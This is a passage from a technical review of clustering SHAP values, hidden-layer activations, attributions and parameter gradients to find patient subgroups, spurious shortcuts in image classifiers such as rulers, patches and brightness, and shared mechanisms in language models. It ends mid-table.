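|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 16 artificial groups | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Photographs of clothing | 10 types of clothing | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| UK Biobank brain measurements | 4 age groups | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gene activity in cancer patients | 6 immune subtypes | 0.10 | 0.68 |

This is the best evidence that attributions can find better groups. The clusters are compared with the original classes, which the model never saw and which don't depend on the distances in either table. Simpler preprocessing doesn't explain the gap. Reducing the cancer data to two dimensions with t-SNE before clustering raised the match for both, but only to 0.28 for the features, compared with 0.73 for the SHAP values.

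Even so, the test favours attributions, because Schulz and colleagues built the merged labels from the subtypes they wanted to recover. To distinguish three immune subtypes from the other three, the random forest has to learn what sets each of them apart, and these differences appear in the attributions. A model that predicts a diagnosis may not need to learn such differences. Suppose two forms of a disease raise the same blood marker but differ in a second measurement, which varies just as much among healthy people. A model that separates ill from healthy people needs only the marker, so both forms would have the same attributions, whereas clustering the features might separate them.

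The brain measurements show that attributions can do poorly even in a favourable case. The random forest had to distinguish the youngest and oldest quarters of participants from the middle two, so participants could get the same label for being young or for being old. SHAP values still recovered the age groups only weakly.

### Groups that the outcome hides

The choice of outcome determines which groups can appear. In *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery*, Cooper, Doyle and Bourke (2021) applied the method to self-reported symptoms from 2,479 people who had tested positive for COVID-19. According to *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, they computed SHAP values from an XGBoost model, reduced them with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN. They found 16 distinct presentations, which simple rules about symptoms could tell apart.

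*Making useful clusters using SHAP values* (2022) summarises Cooper's account of the method, in which the model predicts whether a person is infected. The clusters therefore group people by the symptoms that made infection look likely or unlikely. A severe symptom that is equally common in people without COVID-19 would have little effect on the prediction, and therefore on the clusters, even if it mattered greatly for treatment. Clustering the attributions of a model trained to predict hospital admission might divide the same people differently. Cooper and colleagues left it to future work to determine how their 16 groups relate to prognosis.

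The ADNI data provide a real example of a group that disappeared. Two groups of cognitively normal people with different numbers of APOE e4 copies were separate in the features but fell into the same cluster of SHAP values. This makes sense for a model that predicts current diagnosis, since people with and without the variant can both be cognitively normal, and cognitive tests are more direct evidence. But the difference would matter to a researcher studying which healthy people may develop Alzheimer's later.

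Defenders of the method usually reply that removing such differences is its purpose. *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases* argues that taking the outcome into account makes the clusters more clinically relevant, because irrelevant features contribute little to the grouping. Clusters of raw features also depend on weights chosen without using the outcome, such as the equal weights that standardising gives every column.

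Clustering the raw features can also give unreliable groups. *Multi-method phenotyping of Long COVID patients using high-dimensional symptom data* compares several algorithms on 162 reported symptoms and finds that the symptoms varied smoothly between patients and that the clusters depended strongly on the algorithm.

This reply works if the researcher wants to know how a model reaches its predictions, or which differences matter for a particular outcome. It does not support the stronger claim that SHAP clusters are disease subtypes, which needs evidence from outside the model.

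### Validating patient subgroups

The most direct evidence would come from an outcome that the researchers did not use for training, such as survival or response to a treatment. Clusters with different predicted risks will often differ in such outcomes anyway, because sicker people tend to do worse, so the useful comparison is between people with the same predicted risk but different clusters. For the two Alzheimer's clusters with almost identical predictions, researchers could check whether one group declined faster or responded better to a drug. If knowing a person's cluster doesn't help predict these outcomes beyond the model's prediction, the clusters may still describe the model well but have no demonstrated medical use.

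The subgroups should also outperform simpler ones. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, a study of women with migraine, includes two such checks. The researchers clustered the SHAP values again within a narrow band of middle-aged women, to see whether the original clusters merely divided the participants by age. They also clustered the raw values of age and three measures of migraine severity, and used the adjusted Rand index to compare these clusters with the SHAP clusters. Another baseline would be to multiply each standardised feature by its overall importance in the model before clustering. If this gives the same groups, the benefit comes from weighting the features, and computing separate attributions for every patient adds little.

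Clusters also need to be stable, although a stable cluster can still be an artefact of the model. The migraine researchers tested stability by repeating their clustering on 1,000 resamples of the data. For supervised clustering, one should also retrain the model on each resample, because otherwise the test leaves out one of the main sources of variation.

*Location and amount of joint involvement differentiates rheumatoid arthritis* shows what a fuller validation can include, though it used SHAP values only to describe clusters it had already formed. It checked how often patients were clustered together across 1,000 random subsets, and whether the clusters merely reflected differences in how physicians reported their findings. It then compared how soon methotrexate treatment failed in each cluster and how many patients were in remission within a year. It also assigned patients from other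 datasets to the clusters to see whether the results held.

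## What changes when the clustering moves to a hidden layer?

Unlike a column in a patient table, a single pixel has almost no fixed meaning, so an image network has to combine many pixels in its hidden layers to build features such as "ruler" or "watermark". To group images by such features, a researcher can cluster either the activations of a hidden layer or the attributions of its units.

### Paths through the layers

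In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) run the training data through a trained network, record the activations, and apply k-means to each layer separately. They then describe each example by the sequence of clusters it passes through. An example in cluster 17 at one layer and cluster 7 at the next has the path 17→7.

One experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy, with 30 clusters in its second hidden layer and 15 in its third. Four paths through these clusters covered 97.3% of the zeros. In the second layer these zeros fell into four clusters, each with its own style of handwriting, but in the third layer they all shared one cluster, so clustering only the third layer would miss the differences in style. Rare paths led to odd examples, such as a few zeros that passed through a cluster made up mostly of sixes.

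The method also works on time series. İrsoy and Alpaydın clustered the activations of a recurrent network at every step as it read handwriting one pen position at a time. The digits 2, 3 and 7 shared a cluster while the pen drew the rounded stroke they all have at the top right. The 7s moved to another cluster once the stroke had gone far enough down, and the 3s separated from the 2s later.

*Cluster Paths* extends this into a testable hypothesis that the network should treat inputs with the same path similarly. The researchers train a random forest to predict the network's output from the path alone, and count how often its predictions match that output. They do this for a network that sorts celebrity portraits into five categories (bald, black, blond, brown or grey hair).

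| Cluster labels given to the random forest | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| Earlier layers and final layer, 5 clusters | 81% |
| Earlier layers and final layer, 10 clusters | 88% |
| Earlier layers and final layer, 15 clusters | about 90% |

The network picks its answer from the scores in the final layer, so the exact activations there determine the output. Replacing them with one of five cluster labels cut the agreement to 71%, because k-means draws its boundaries without regard to where the prediction changes. The network is therefore likely to treat portraits with the same path alike, but even the best version was wrong for about one portrait in ten. Adding clusters helps, but doubling the clusters in one layer also doubles the number of paths someone may have to inspect, because the number of possible paths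 is the product of the cluster counts.

For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the researchers clustered four layers into 20, 20, 20 and 100 groups, which allows 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 of these occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. This was still a lot of paths to look at, so the researchers had a language model compare paths that differed at a single layer and suggest a name for each branch. At the earliest layer, it suggested names such as "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones".

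They also used rare paths to flag images unlike the training data. To do this, they reduced each layer's activations to six summary statistics before clustering. Averaged over seven kinds of unfamiliar image, the method ranked a familiar image as more normal than an unfamiliar one about 97% of the time, for each of three networks. A simple method based on the network's confidence did so between 72% and 96% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the paths, because the researchers chose the number of clusters using a collection of random images that also seems to have supplied one of the seven test sets.

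### A planted shortcut

*Cluster Paths* tested whether paths can expose a spurious feature by adding a coloured square to pictures of cats and dogs, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The trained network was 96.5% accurate on similar pictures, but only 54% accurate when the colours were random, so it had learned the colour and little about the animals.

They then clustered 10,000 images at four layers. One path contained 4,526 dogs and 52 cats, and all but two of these images had a blue square. At least 50 of the 52 cats must therefore have had blue squares, so the path grouped images by the colour of the square even when the animal was a cat. Another path contained nearly all the images with red squares. A third contained 847 images with squares of many colours, and about half of these images were of cats.

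The result shows that clustering activations can reveal a shortcut when it dominates the network's behavior. Attribution maps for individual images revealed the same shortcut, with almost all the attribution on the red and blue squares. The comparison doesn't show whether clustering those maps, or the images themselves, would have produced the same groups.

### Information that the output does not use

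Activation clusters are harder to interpret when no single feature dominates, because a network can compute a feature without using it for the output in question. The unused unit in the four-example network was an artificial case, but real cases occur in networks with several outputs. İrsoy and Alpaydın also trained a network to predict 40 attributes of celebrity portraits from the same hidden layers. The portraits labelled "rosy cheeks" came mainly from two clusters, which differed in hair colour. Several of the 40 attributes are hair colours, so training favours encoding hair colour whether or not it helps predict rosy cheeks. The activations are the same for all 40 outputs, so clustering them cannot show whether the network uses hair colour to predict rosy cheeks.

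*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes a spurious feature that activations failed to reveal. The researchers trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one network, they added a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels to a quarter of the aeroplanes. For the other, they added the patch to a tenth of all images and relabelled those images "aeroplane". This is called a backdoor, because anyone can then trigger the label by adding the patch. To look for the patched images among those labelled "aeroplane", they ranked the images by their distance from the mean along the direction in which the activations varied most.

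The ranking identified the backdoor images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but barely beat chance (about 0.5) on the aeroplanes with patches. The backdoor images were really cats, ships and so on, so they differed from aeroplanes in many ways besides the patch. The patched images were still of aeroplanes, and patches were not the main source of variation among the aeroplane images. The test used only one direction, so a full clustering might have done better. The researchers tried SpRAy only on other datasets, so it is unknown whether attributions would have found these patches.

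### Spurious cues at middling activation levels

Removing most of the ordinary examples before clustering can make a rare cue visible. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) selected examples by the activation of an output unit, which is the network's score for one class. They took examples with scores near zero, where the network is undecided, whereas researchers usually look at those with the highest scores.

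The first test used images of simple shapes. Squares tended to be on the left in the training images, so the network learned to associate the left side with squares. The six images with the highest "square" score were all large squares and gave no sign that position mattered. But of six images sampled from those scoring near zero, three showed other shapes on the left.

The main experiment used a network that labels celebrity portraits as blond or not blond. Only 1% of the training images showed blond men, so being female was a useful but spurious cue for "blond". When O'Mahony and colleagues clustered the last hidden layer's activations for the whole dataset, they found no meaningful groups that reflected this cue. They then kept only the portraits with middling scores, removed likely labelling errors and clustered the same activations into three groups. One group showed people with hair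 between brown and blond, another contained portraits with poor lighting or other oddities, and the third showed blond people with features the researchers describe as masculine, such as short hair or a certain jaw shape.

The selection step adds information about the output that the activations do not provide. It also leaves fewer of the common examples that would otherwise determine the clusters. However, someone still has to recognise the pattern. The researchers increased the number of clusters until a pattern emerged, which is easier to do when you already suspect the answer.

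They tested the groups by retraining the network's final layer on a balanced sample drawn from them. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while mean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On a second benchmark, where the background indicates whether a bird is a water bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8%. GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters all the examples, reached worst-group accuracies of 53.7% and 76.2% on the two benchmarks.

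This retraining also shows that activation clusters don't reveal which of its encoded features a network uses. O'Mahony and colleagues changed only the final layer, so every portrait had the same hidden activations before and after. Any clustering of those activations is identical for the two networks, although one got fewer than half of the worst group right and the other got 85.5% right. The method depends on this difference between what a network encodes and what it uses. They cite earlier evidence that networks learn the intended features well even when their predictions rely on spurious ones.

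Attributions at the same layer would change. The "blond" score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations hⱼ, so with a zero baseline the attribution of unit j is wⱼhⱼ. The squared distance between the attributions of two portraits is then

Σⱼ wⱼ² (hⱼ − h′ⱼ)²

The formula is the same as for linear models, with hidden units in place of input features. For example, one unit might respond to blond hair and another to a feminine face, and two blond people might have activations of (2, 0) and (2, 2). If both weights are 1, their attributions are also 2 apart. If retraining reduces the second weight to 0, their attributions become identical, while their activations remain 2 apart.

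### Which layer?

The handwritten zeros formed four clusters in one layer and one in the next, and the celebrity portraits followed a similar pattern. *Cluster Paths* reports two groups of portraits classified as blond that fell into different clusters only in the first layer clustered. One group had warm, earthy backgrounds and the other had plain black or white ones. Someone who looked only at the later layers would have missed this difference. But the background may still affect the output, because the group with warm backgrounds included several people with brown hair whom the network had wrongly classified as blond.

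Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, measured how much the choice of layer matters. They trained linear classifiers to detect known spurious features from the activations of different layers, then ranked unseen images by the classifiers' outputs. For VGG-16 networks, the table gives the average precision, which is 1 if all the images with the feature come first.

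| Convolutional layer | Pacemaker in chest X-rays | Timestamp in endoscopy images |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 7th | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 10th | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 13th | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The fourth layer was the best of these for timestamps and the worst for pacemakers. These classifiers learned from labels, which clustering does not use. If a classifier trained to find pacemakers can't detect them in the fourth layer, k-means is unlikely to give them their own cluster there. A researcher who doesn't yet know the spurious feature should therefore cluster several layers.

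### Attributions for hidden units

LRP passes relevance through every hidden layer on its way to the input, so stopping at a hidden layer and recording the relevance of each unit gives the attributions for that layer. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels, and each channel responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. With m channels on a grid of h × w positions, an image has m × h × w attributions. Pooling reduces these to m numbers by taking the sum or the maximum over all positions in each channel.

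Pooling removes the dependence on position. For example, a channel that responds to rulers might have relevance 6 in the top left corner of one image and in the bottom right corner of another. On a 2 × 2 grid, the two images give the rows (6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6), which have a squared distance of 72. After pooling, each image has the single number 6, so the distance is zero.

Summing relevance over all positions does not work on input maps, because the total is roughly the output score and cannot distinguish a ruler from a lesion. In a hidden layer, different features can have different channels, so summing over positions within each channel discards where the relevance was but keeps what contributed.

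The sum and the maximum can give different clusters. If a channel has relevance 3 at one position and −3 at another, the sum is 0 and the maximum is 3. If it has relevance 1 at ten positions, the sum is 10 but the maximum is still 1. The sum measures a channel's net contribution, while the maximum is better at preserving a strong contribution from a small area.

Pooling also discards position when position matters, as it did for the blue padding along the borders of the aeroplane photographs. Pooling does not guarantee that a feature gets the same attribution wherever it appears, because later layers may weight positions differently.

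Activations can also be pooled over positions, and without pooling they may be quite sensitive to small shifts in the image. In *Cluster Paths*, shifting portraits by up to 5% of their width and height changed about 19% of the cluster labels, although the network still classified 91% of the portraits correctly.

### From SpRAy to prototypes

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* moved SpRAy from input maps to hidden layers, without pooling. The researchers compared the input maps of a VGG-16 network with attributions at several hidden layers and scored how well the clusters separated at each depth. They give detailed results for three ImageNet classes.

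For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the input maps separated into clusters best. The most distinct laptop cluster contained computer-generated pictures of the same laptop from the same angle, and the most distinct mountain bike cluster contained pictures with a grey border and a watermark. For "swimming trunks", the maps from an intermediate layer separated best. The two most distinct clusters showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the third most distinct showed bare male torsos, which the researchers regard as a spurious feature. They suggest that simple features with a fixed appearance separate best near the input and complex ones separate best deeper in the network. Three classes are little evidence, but a related experiment supports this. When they trained the network to ignore a spurious feature, correcting the input worked best for a jigsaw pattern printed over pictures, and correcting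 a deep layer worked best for the heads of shop mannequins.

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) use hidden-layer attributions to describe the typical ways in which a network recognises a class. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compute one relevance score per channel for every training image of a class. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several bell-shaped clouds. The density of a row of attributions ν is

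p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

where λᵢ is the share of images in cloud i, μᵢ is its centre and Σᵢ describes its shape. Each centre is a prototype. For a new image, one finds the cloud that makes its attributions most likely and subtracts the centre, and the differences show which channels the network used more or less than usual. Unlike k-means, the mixture allows clusters to be stretched in different directions, and it gives a low density to an image that fits none of them.

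On ImageNet, the prototypes exposed several labelling errors, including tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". Other prototypes, such as dogs with tennis balls and lynxes behind fences, pointed to possible shortcuts.

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX to networks that mark flooded areas or detect cars in drone images. With four clusters, the car detections divided into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry vehicles. The researchers call these groups strategies, but they clustered attributions from a layer at the very start of the network, where units mostly respond to colours and edges. A deeper layer might have grouped the cars by something other than colour.

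The prototypes also helped to explain an error in which the network mistook a window on a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the detection because a channel for car side windows contributed much more than it does for typical white cars.

### Rulers, black circles and brightness

Pahde and colleagues compared input maps with hidden-layer attributions for the same images. Their main example is a ResNet-50 trained on photographs from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images showing eight types of skin lesion. They analysed only the melanoma images, because clustering several classes together might only recover the classes. For the hidden layer, they kept each channel's maximum LRP score after the third of the network's four main blocks. They measured cosine distances between images and plotted the result in two dimensions.

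Some of the photographs have a black circle around the lesion, left by the microscope. These images formed a cluster in both the input maps and the hidden layer, and the hidden-layer cluster contained a wider variety of them. Images with rulers formed a cluster only in the hidden layer. When Pahde and colleagues marked the ruler images in the plot of input maps, they were scattered all over it. Position could explain the difference, because the circle is always in roughly the same place, while a ruler can lie along any side of the lesion.

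The comparison somewhat favours the hidden layer, because the researchers picked the ruler images for being close together in the hidden-layer plot. A group chosen this way will usually look more scattered in any other plot. The dataset has labels for rulers, so one could instead mark every image with a ruler in both plots, or calculate how well each clustering recovers them.

The network's reliance on the rulers is also less certain than its reliance on the circles. In a version of the network trained with an artificial circle on 20% of the melanoma images, adding the circle to every test image reduced accuracy from 87% to 28%. Pahde and colleagues report no such test for rulers. Mikołajczyk and colleagues did add rulers to skin photographs and found that they hardly affected a different network, so the test would be worth running here.

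In the study, the researchers compared several ways of clustering hidden-layer attributions on each of three other medical datasets. They applied SpRAy and PCX to the images and also clustered the channels, which they treated as neurons. They counted a group as an outlier if it lay far from the rest of its class.

| Spurious feature | Images, with SpRAy | Neurons | Images, with PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
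| Raised brightness in chest X-rays (10% of the class) | Clear outlier | Not found | One prototype |
| Pacemaker in chest X-rays | Clear outlier | Outlier | No clear prototype |
| Timestamp in endoscopy images (10% of the class) | Clear outlier | Coherent group | One prototype |
| Insertion tube in endoscopy images | Coherent group, not an outlier | Coherent group | One prototype |
| Noise in heart recordings (50% of the class) | Coherent group, not an outlier | Outlier | One prototype, half of the test recordings |

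The researchers planted the brightness shift, the timestamp and the noise themselves, and adding them to the test data confirmed that the networks had learned them. When they brightened every X-ray, for example, the VGG-16 network's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and the share of healthy hearts it labelled as enlarged rose from 7% to 58%.

Brightness was easy to find by clustering images but hard to find by clustering neurons. A researcher can see that one cluster of images is brighter than the others. To understand a neuron, the researcher looks at the images for which it matters most, but bright X-rays also show ribs, lungs and a heart, so the brightness was not obvious even for the neurons that PCX linked to it. The same happened with a vision transformer, so the problem is not limited to one kind of network.

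The brightness result does not show that attributions were necessary. A brighter X-ray differs from the others at nearly every pixel, so clustering the raw images, or simply sorting them by average brightness, might have worked just as well.

Half of the heart recordings in the class contained the noise, so relying on it was normal behaviour for the network, and a search for outliers would have missed it. PCX describes all the clusters of a class, large and small, so it gave the noisy recordings their own prototype.

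### Activations and attributions at the same layer

Clustering pooled hidden-layer attributions instead of input maps changes both the features and how position is treated. Finding out what the attributions themselves add requires comparing them with activations from the same layer.

Dreyer and colleagues argue that relevance filters out features that are active but irrelevant to the prediction. They illustrate this with UMAP plots of activations and attributions from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for eight ImageNet classes of large and small cats. The classes overlap less in the attribution plot. But if they computed each image's attributions for its own class, as PCX normally does, part of the separation comes from the labels. The plots also compare different classes, whereas someone looking for a shortcut needs to find groups within one class.

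They also compared prototypes built from attributions and from activations on 20 ImageNet classes, and concluded that attributions were better. They tested faithfulness, one of their criteria, by removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how much the network's confidence changed. Heydari and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 validation images. Ranking channels by their activations predicted the effect of removing or restoring them only slightly better than a random order, while LRP and two gradient-based methods did much better.

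Many strongly active channels therefore had little effect on the output, yet they would still count towards the distances between activations. This supports the argument for attributions only indirectly, because the test ranks the channels of one image at a time. Across images, a channel that always matters little can still be correlated with one that matters a lot, and activations and attributions would then give similar clusters.

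Pahde and colleagues compared activations with attributions at one layer, but they were clustering neurons. To cluster them by activation, they used DORA (Data-agnostic Representation Analysis), which finds inputs that strongly activate each neuron and records how the other neurons respond to them. Two neurons are close if they respond to similar inputs. To cluster by relevance, they compared the columns of the attribution table, so two neurons are close if they matter for the same images.

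Both methods found a group of neurons in the skin network that respond to rulers. DORA also found neurons for white hair, while the relevance analysis found neurons for a bluish tint. The relevance analysis first covered only melanoma images, and when the researchers repeated it for ordinary moles, it found white hair too. This fits the idea that a network may compute a feature for every image but use it mainly for some classes. The two methods also use different inputs and distances, so the choice between activations and attributions may not explain all of the difference in results.

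Pahde and colleagues clustered the images only by their attributions, so their study can't show whether activations would have grouped the ruler images equally well. This would be simple to test by taking the activations after the same block, keeping the maximum for each channel, applying the same cosine distance to the same melanoma images, and checking both clusterings against the ruler labels. If the activations produced an equally clear ruler cluster, the advantage over input maps would come from the hidden layer's features and the pooling, and the attributions would have added little.

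## What should be clustered to find mechanisms in a language model?

A language model predicts each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it, so one example is a token together with its context. Researchers usually cluster these examples to find which predictions the model makes by the same mechanism, meaning the same steps of internal computation. They could group the examples by their text, by the activations that the text produces, or by attributions, which are scores that trace a prediction to parts of the model. Several studies have used attributions, but none of them reports clusters of all three data types for the same examples, so the evidence for choosing one type over another is mostly indirect.

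### Similar text, different computation

Sentences that look different can share a mechanism. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced how Pythia-70M, a small open language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars", the verb has to agree with the first noun, not the nearer one. The words between the first noun and the verb have different grammar in the two sentences, but more than 85% of the internal features that mattered were the same. Both sentence types overlapped less with simple sentences that begin "The parents".

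Nearly identical prompts can also depend on different parts of a model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask what one of the boxes contains. With eight objects in the list, questions about the first and eighth objects are worded almost identically. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the connections that best explained the answers about the first object recovered only 27% of the model's behaviour on questions about the eighth, compared with 93% for the connections selected for the eighth. Clustering these prompts by their wording would probably not separate the two kinds of question.

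### Clustering parameter gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units, such as facts or skills, each of which the model either has or has not learned. To look for these units, they clustered tokens by their parameter gradients. If the model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the gradients for the weights in that module should be similar, and the gradients for all other weights should be close to zero.

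They scale every gradient to length 1, which leaves only its direction, ĝ. The similarity of examples i and j depends on the angle between their directions:

sᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(ĝᵢ · ĝⱼ) / π

The similarity between two examples is 1 if their gradients point the same way, ½ if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. Spectral clustering then groups the examples by these similarities.

Parameter gradients are related to attributions, but they leave out the weight itself. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, the gradient of the loss L for that weight is

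∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = aᵢ δⱼ

where δⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to the total input of unit j. Multiplying each gradient by its weight and adding up over j gives aᵢ times the slope of the loss with respect to aᵢ, which is a common hidden-layer attribution.

This difference can change the clusters. In the earlier four-example network, the weights from the three hidden units to the output are 1, 1 and 0, so the output doesn't use the third unit. Example A has activations (1, 0, 5) and hidden-layer attributions (1, 0, 0). The gradient of the output with respect to the three weights is (1, 0, 5), the same as the activations. Its third entry is large because changing the third weight would change the output. Clustering these gradients would therefore split the examples by the unused unit, as clustering the activations did. Gradient clusters can reflect features that a model computes but hardly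 uses.

Michaud and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, using the same small Pythia model. They kept only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above about 90%, since a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it. They also left out many tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. These tokens were common and had clustered poorly in early trials. They ignored the gradients of the weights that convert tokens to and from activations, because these may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.

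With 400 clusters, many groups had a recognisable theme. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, using the same rule to predict different numbers. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later". But most clusters from the Pythia model contained predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues read through them and found that the examples in a cluster usually shared a reason for the prediction as well as the token. They give no score for this, so it is unclear how much the gradients improve on grouping examples by the next token.

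The method was also tested on an artificial task where the right groups were known. A network learned 500 subtasks, in each of which it had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. On average, gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, which supports using them to find the groups. But the cluster sizes did not match the subtask frequencies. The frequencies fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.4, while the cluster sizes gave an exponent of about −1.1. The size of a gradient cluster is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often a model uses a skill.

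### More than one skill per token

Putting every token in exactly one cluster assumes that each prediction depends on one skill. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than just one, which suggests that predicting them takes several skills. They kept confident predictions for clustering partly because they expected these to depend on fewer skills.

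Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, drops the assumption by describing each gradient as a combination of shared directions:

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ

The directions dⱼ are the "atoms". Most of the coefficients αᵢⱼ are zero, so each document uses only a few atoms but can belong to several groups. Before the decomposition, Rosser rescales the gradients so that directions in which the loss has high curvature do not dominate. The experiment used 5,000 instruction-response pairs on which Gemma-3 4B, an open language model from Google, had been fine-tuned.

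The most coherent atoms followed the type of task, not the topic. Different atoms grouped short factual questions, grammar corrections, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories, whether the text was about science or history. This is the result we would hope for from a method that looks for shared computation. But the training data were a mixture of such tasks, and an instruction to correct a sentence is worded differently from a sum. Clustering the text might therefore have recovered some of these groups, but the experiments do not cluster the same documents by text or activations for comparison.

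Most atoms were not coherent. Rosser measured coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of an atom's 20 most typical documents. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The result also depended on the penalty that keeps the coefficients sparse. At a tenth of the chosen penalty, a typical atom covered about 2,500 documents, half the dataset, and at ten times the chosen penalty, all the coefficients were zero.

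Rosser then tested five atoms by adding them to the model's weights or subtracting them. The table gives the share of responses with each behaviour, and the highest and lowest shares across all sizes of change.

| Behaviour | Coherence of the atom | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
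| Bulleted list | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered list | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is strong evidence that this atom affects that behaviour. The decreases are weaker evidence, because a large enough change to the weights can damage a model generally. Rosser reports that the model lost coherence at the largest changes for the yes-or-no atom. Testing random changes of the same size would help to show whether the decreases are specific to the atom or come from general damage. Steering also doesn't test whether this type of data was the right one to cluster, because the average gradient of documents found by searching for bullet characters might steer the model just as well.

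The table also shows that coherence doesn't reliably predict an atom's effect, since the bulleted-list atom was among the least coherent of the five. Discarding every group with a low coherence score could therefore remove useful ones.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also avoid assigning each input to a single skill, but they do so by decomposing the model's weights into parts, only a few of which are needed for any input. Their method groups parts of the model instead of examples.

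### Feature activations or feature effects

Marks and colleagues looked for mechanisms in terms of features that people can interpret. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. If x is the vector of activations at some point in the model, then

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ

where b is a constant, vᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activation, which is zero for most features. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 for interpretability, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons.

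Marks and colleagues also estimate each feature's effect, which is how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The simplest estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, then reverses the sign. The effects are therefore hidden-layer attributions whose columns are features instead of neurons.

One of their experiments used these effects to find out what a classifier relied on. They trained it to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The effects identified 67 features that mattered to the classifier, without using gender labels. The researchers judged 55 of these irrelevant to the profession, including several that responded to gendered words. Switching off those 55 features raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies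 from 61.9% to 88.5%.

Marks and colleagues went on to cluster tokens automatically. An appendix lists five kinds of rows that they tried:

- activations of the model's ordinary units
- activations of the autoencoder features
- estimated effects of the ordinary units
- estimated effects of the features
- parameter gradients, following Michaud and colleagues.

This is almost exactly the comparison needed, but the paper does not report how the resulting clusters differ. It gives no agreement scores, does not judge which rows worked best, and describes evaluating the clusters as an open problem.

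The methods also differed in ways that would complicate a comparison. The researchers used spectral clustering on 8,192 examples for activations and effects, but k-means on 100,000 examples for gradients, after compressing each gradient to 30,000 random combinations of its values. Because contexts vary in length, they either kept the activations and effects at the last few tokens or summed them over the whole context. Summing discards where in the text a feature was active.

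The examples in a cluster can look like a single skill even when the model uses more than one mechanism, as two published clusters show. In the first, the model predicted "to" before a verb. Researchers traced the features involved and found two separate routes. One responded to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other responded to an object in between, as in "They asked us to". The second cluster contained numbered sequences, for which the model combined general features for counting up with narrow ones that responded to a particular number in a repeated pattern.

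### Clustering the edges of a circuit

Rai and colleagues provide the most thorough test of whether attribution clusters correspond to mechanisms. They work with circuits. A language model can be drawn as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Attention heads, for example, are components that move information between tokens. A circuit is a small part of the graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task.

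To measure how well a circuit C does this, the researchers replace the values on all other edges with values from a contrasting prompt. They then record m, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the contrasting prompt's answer. The faithfulness of the circuit is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. If the gap is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything replaced and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 2.8/4, or 0.7. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, although scores above 1 and below 0 can also occur.

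Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging each edge's attribution over a dataset and keeping the highest-scoring edges. This produces one circuit even if the examples depend on several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an equal mix of two unrelated tasks, addition and the questions about boxes. The table shows the faithfulness of the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

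| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
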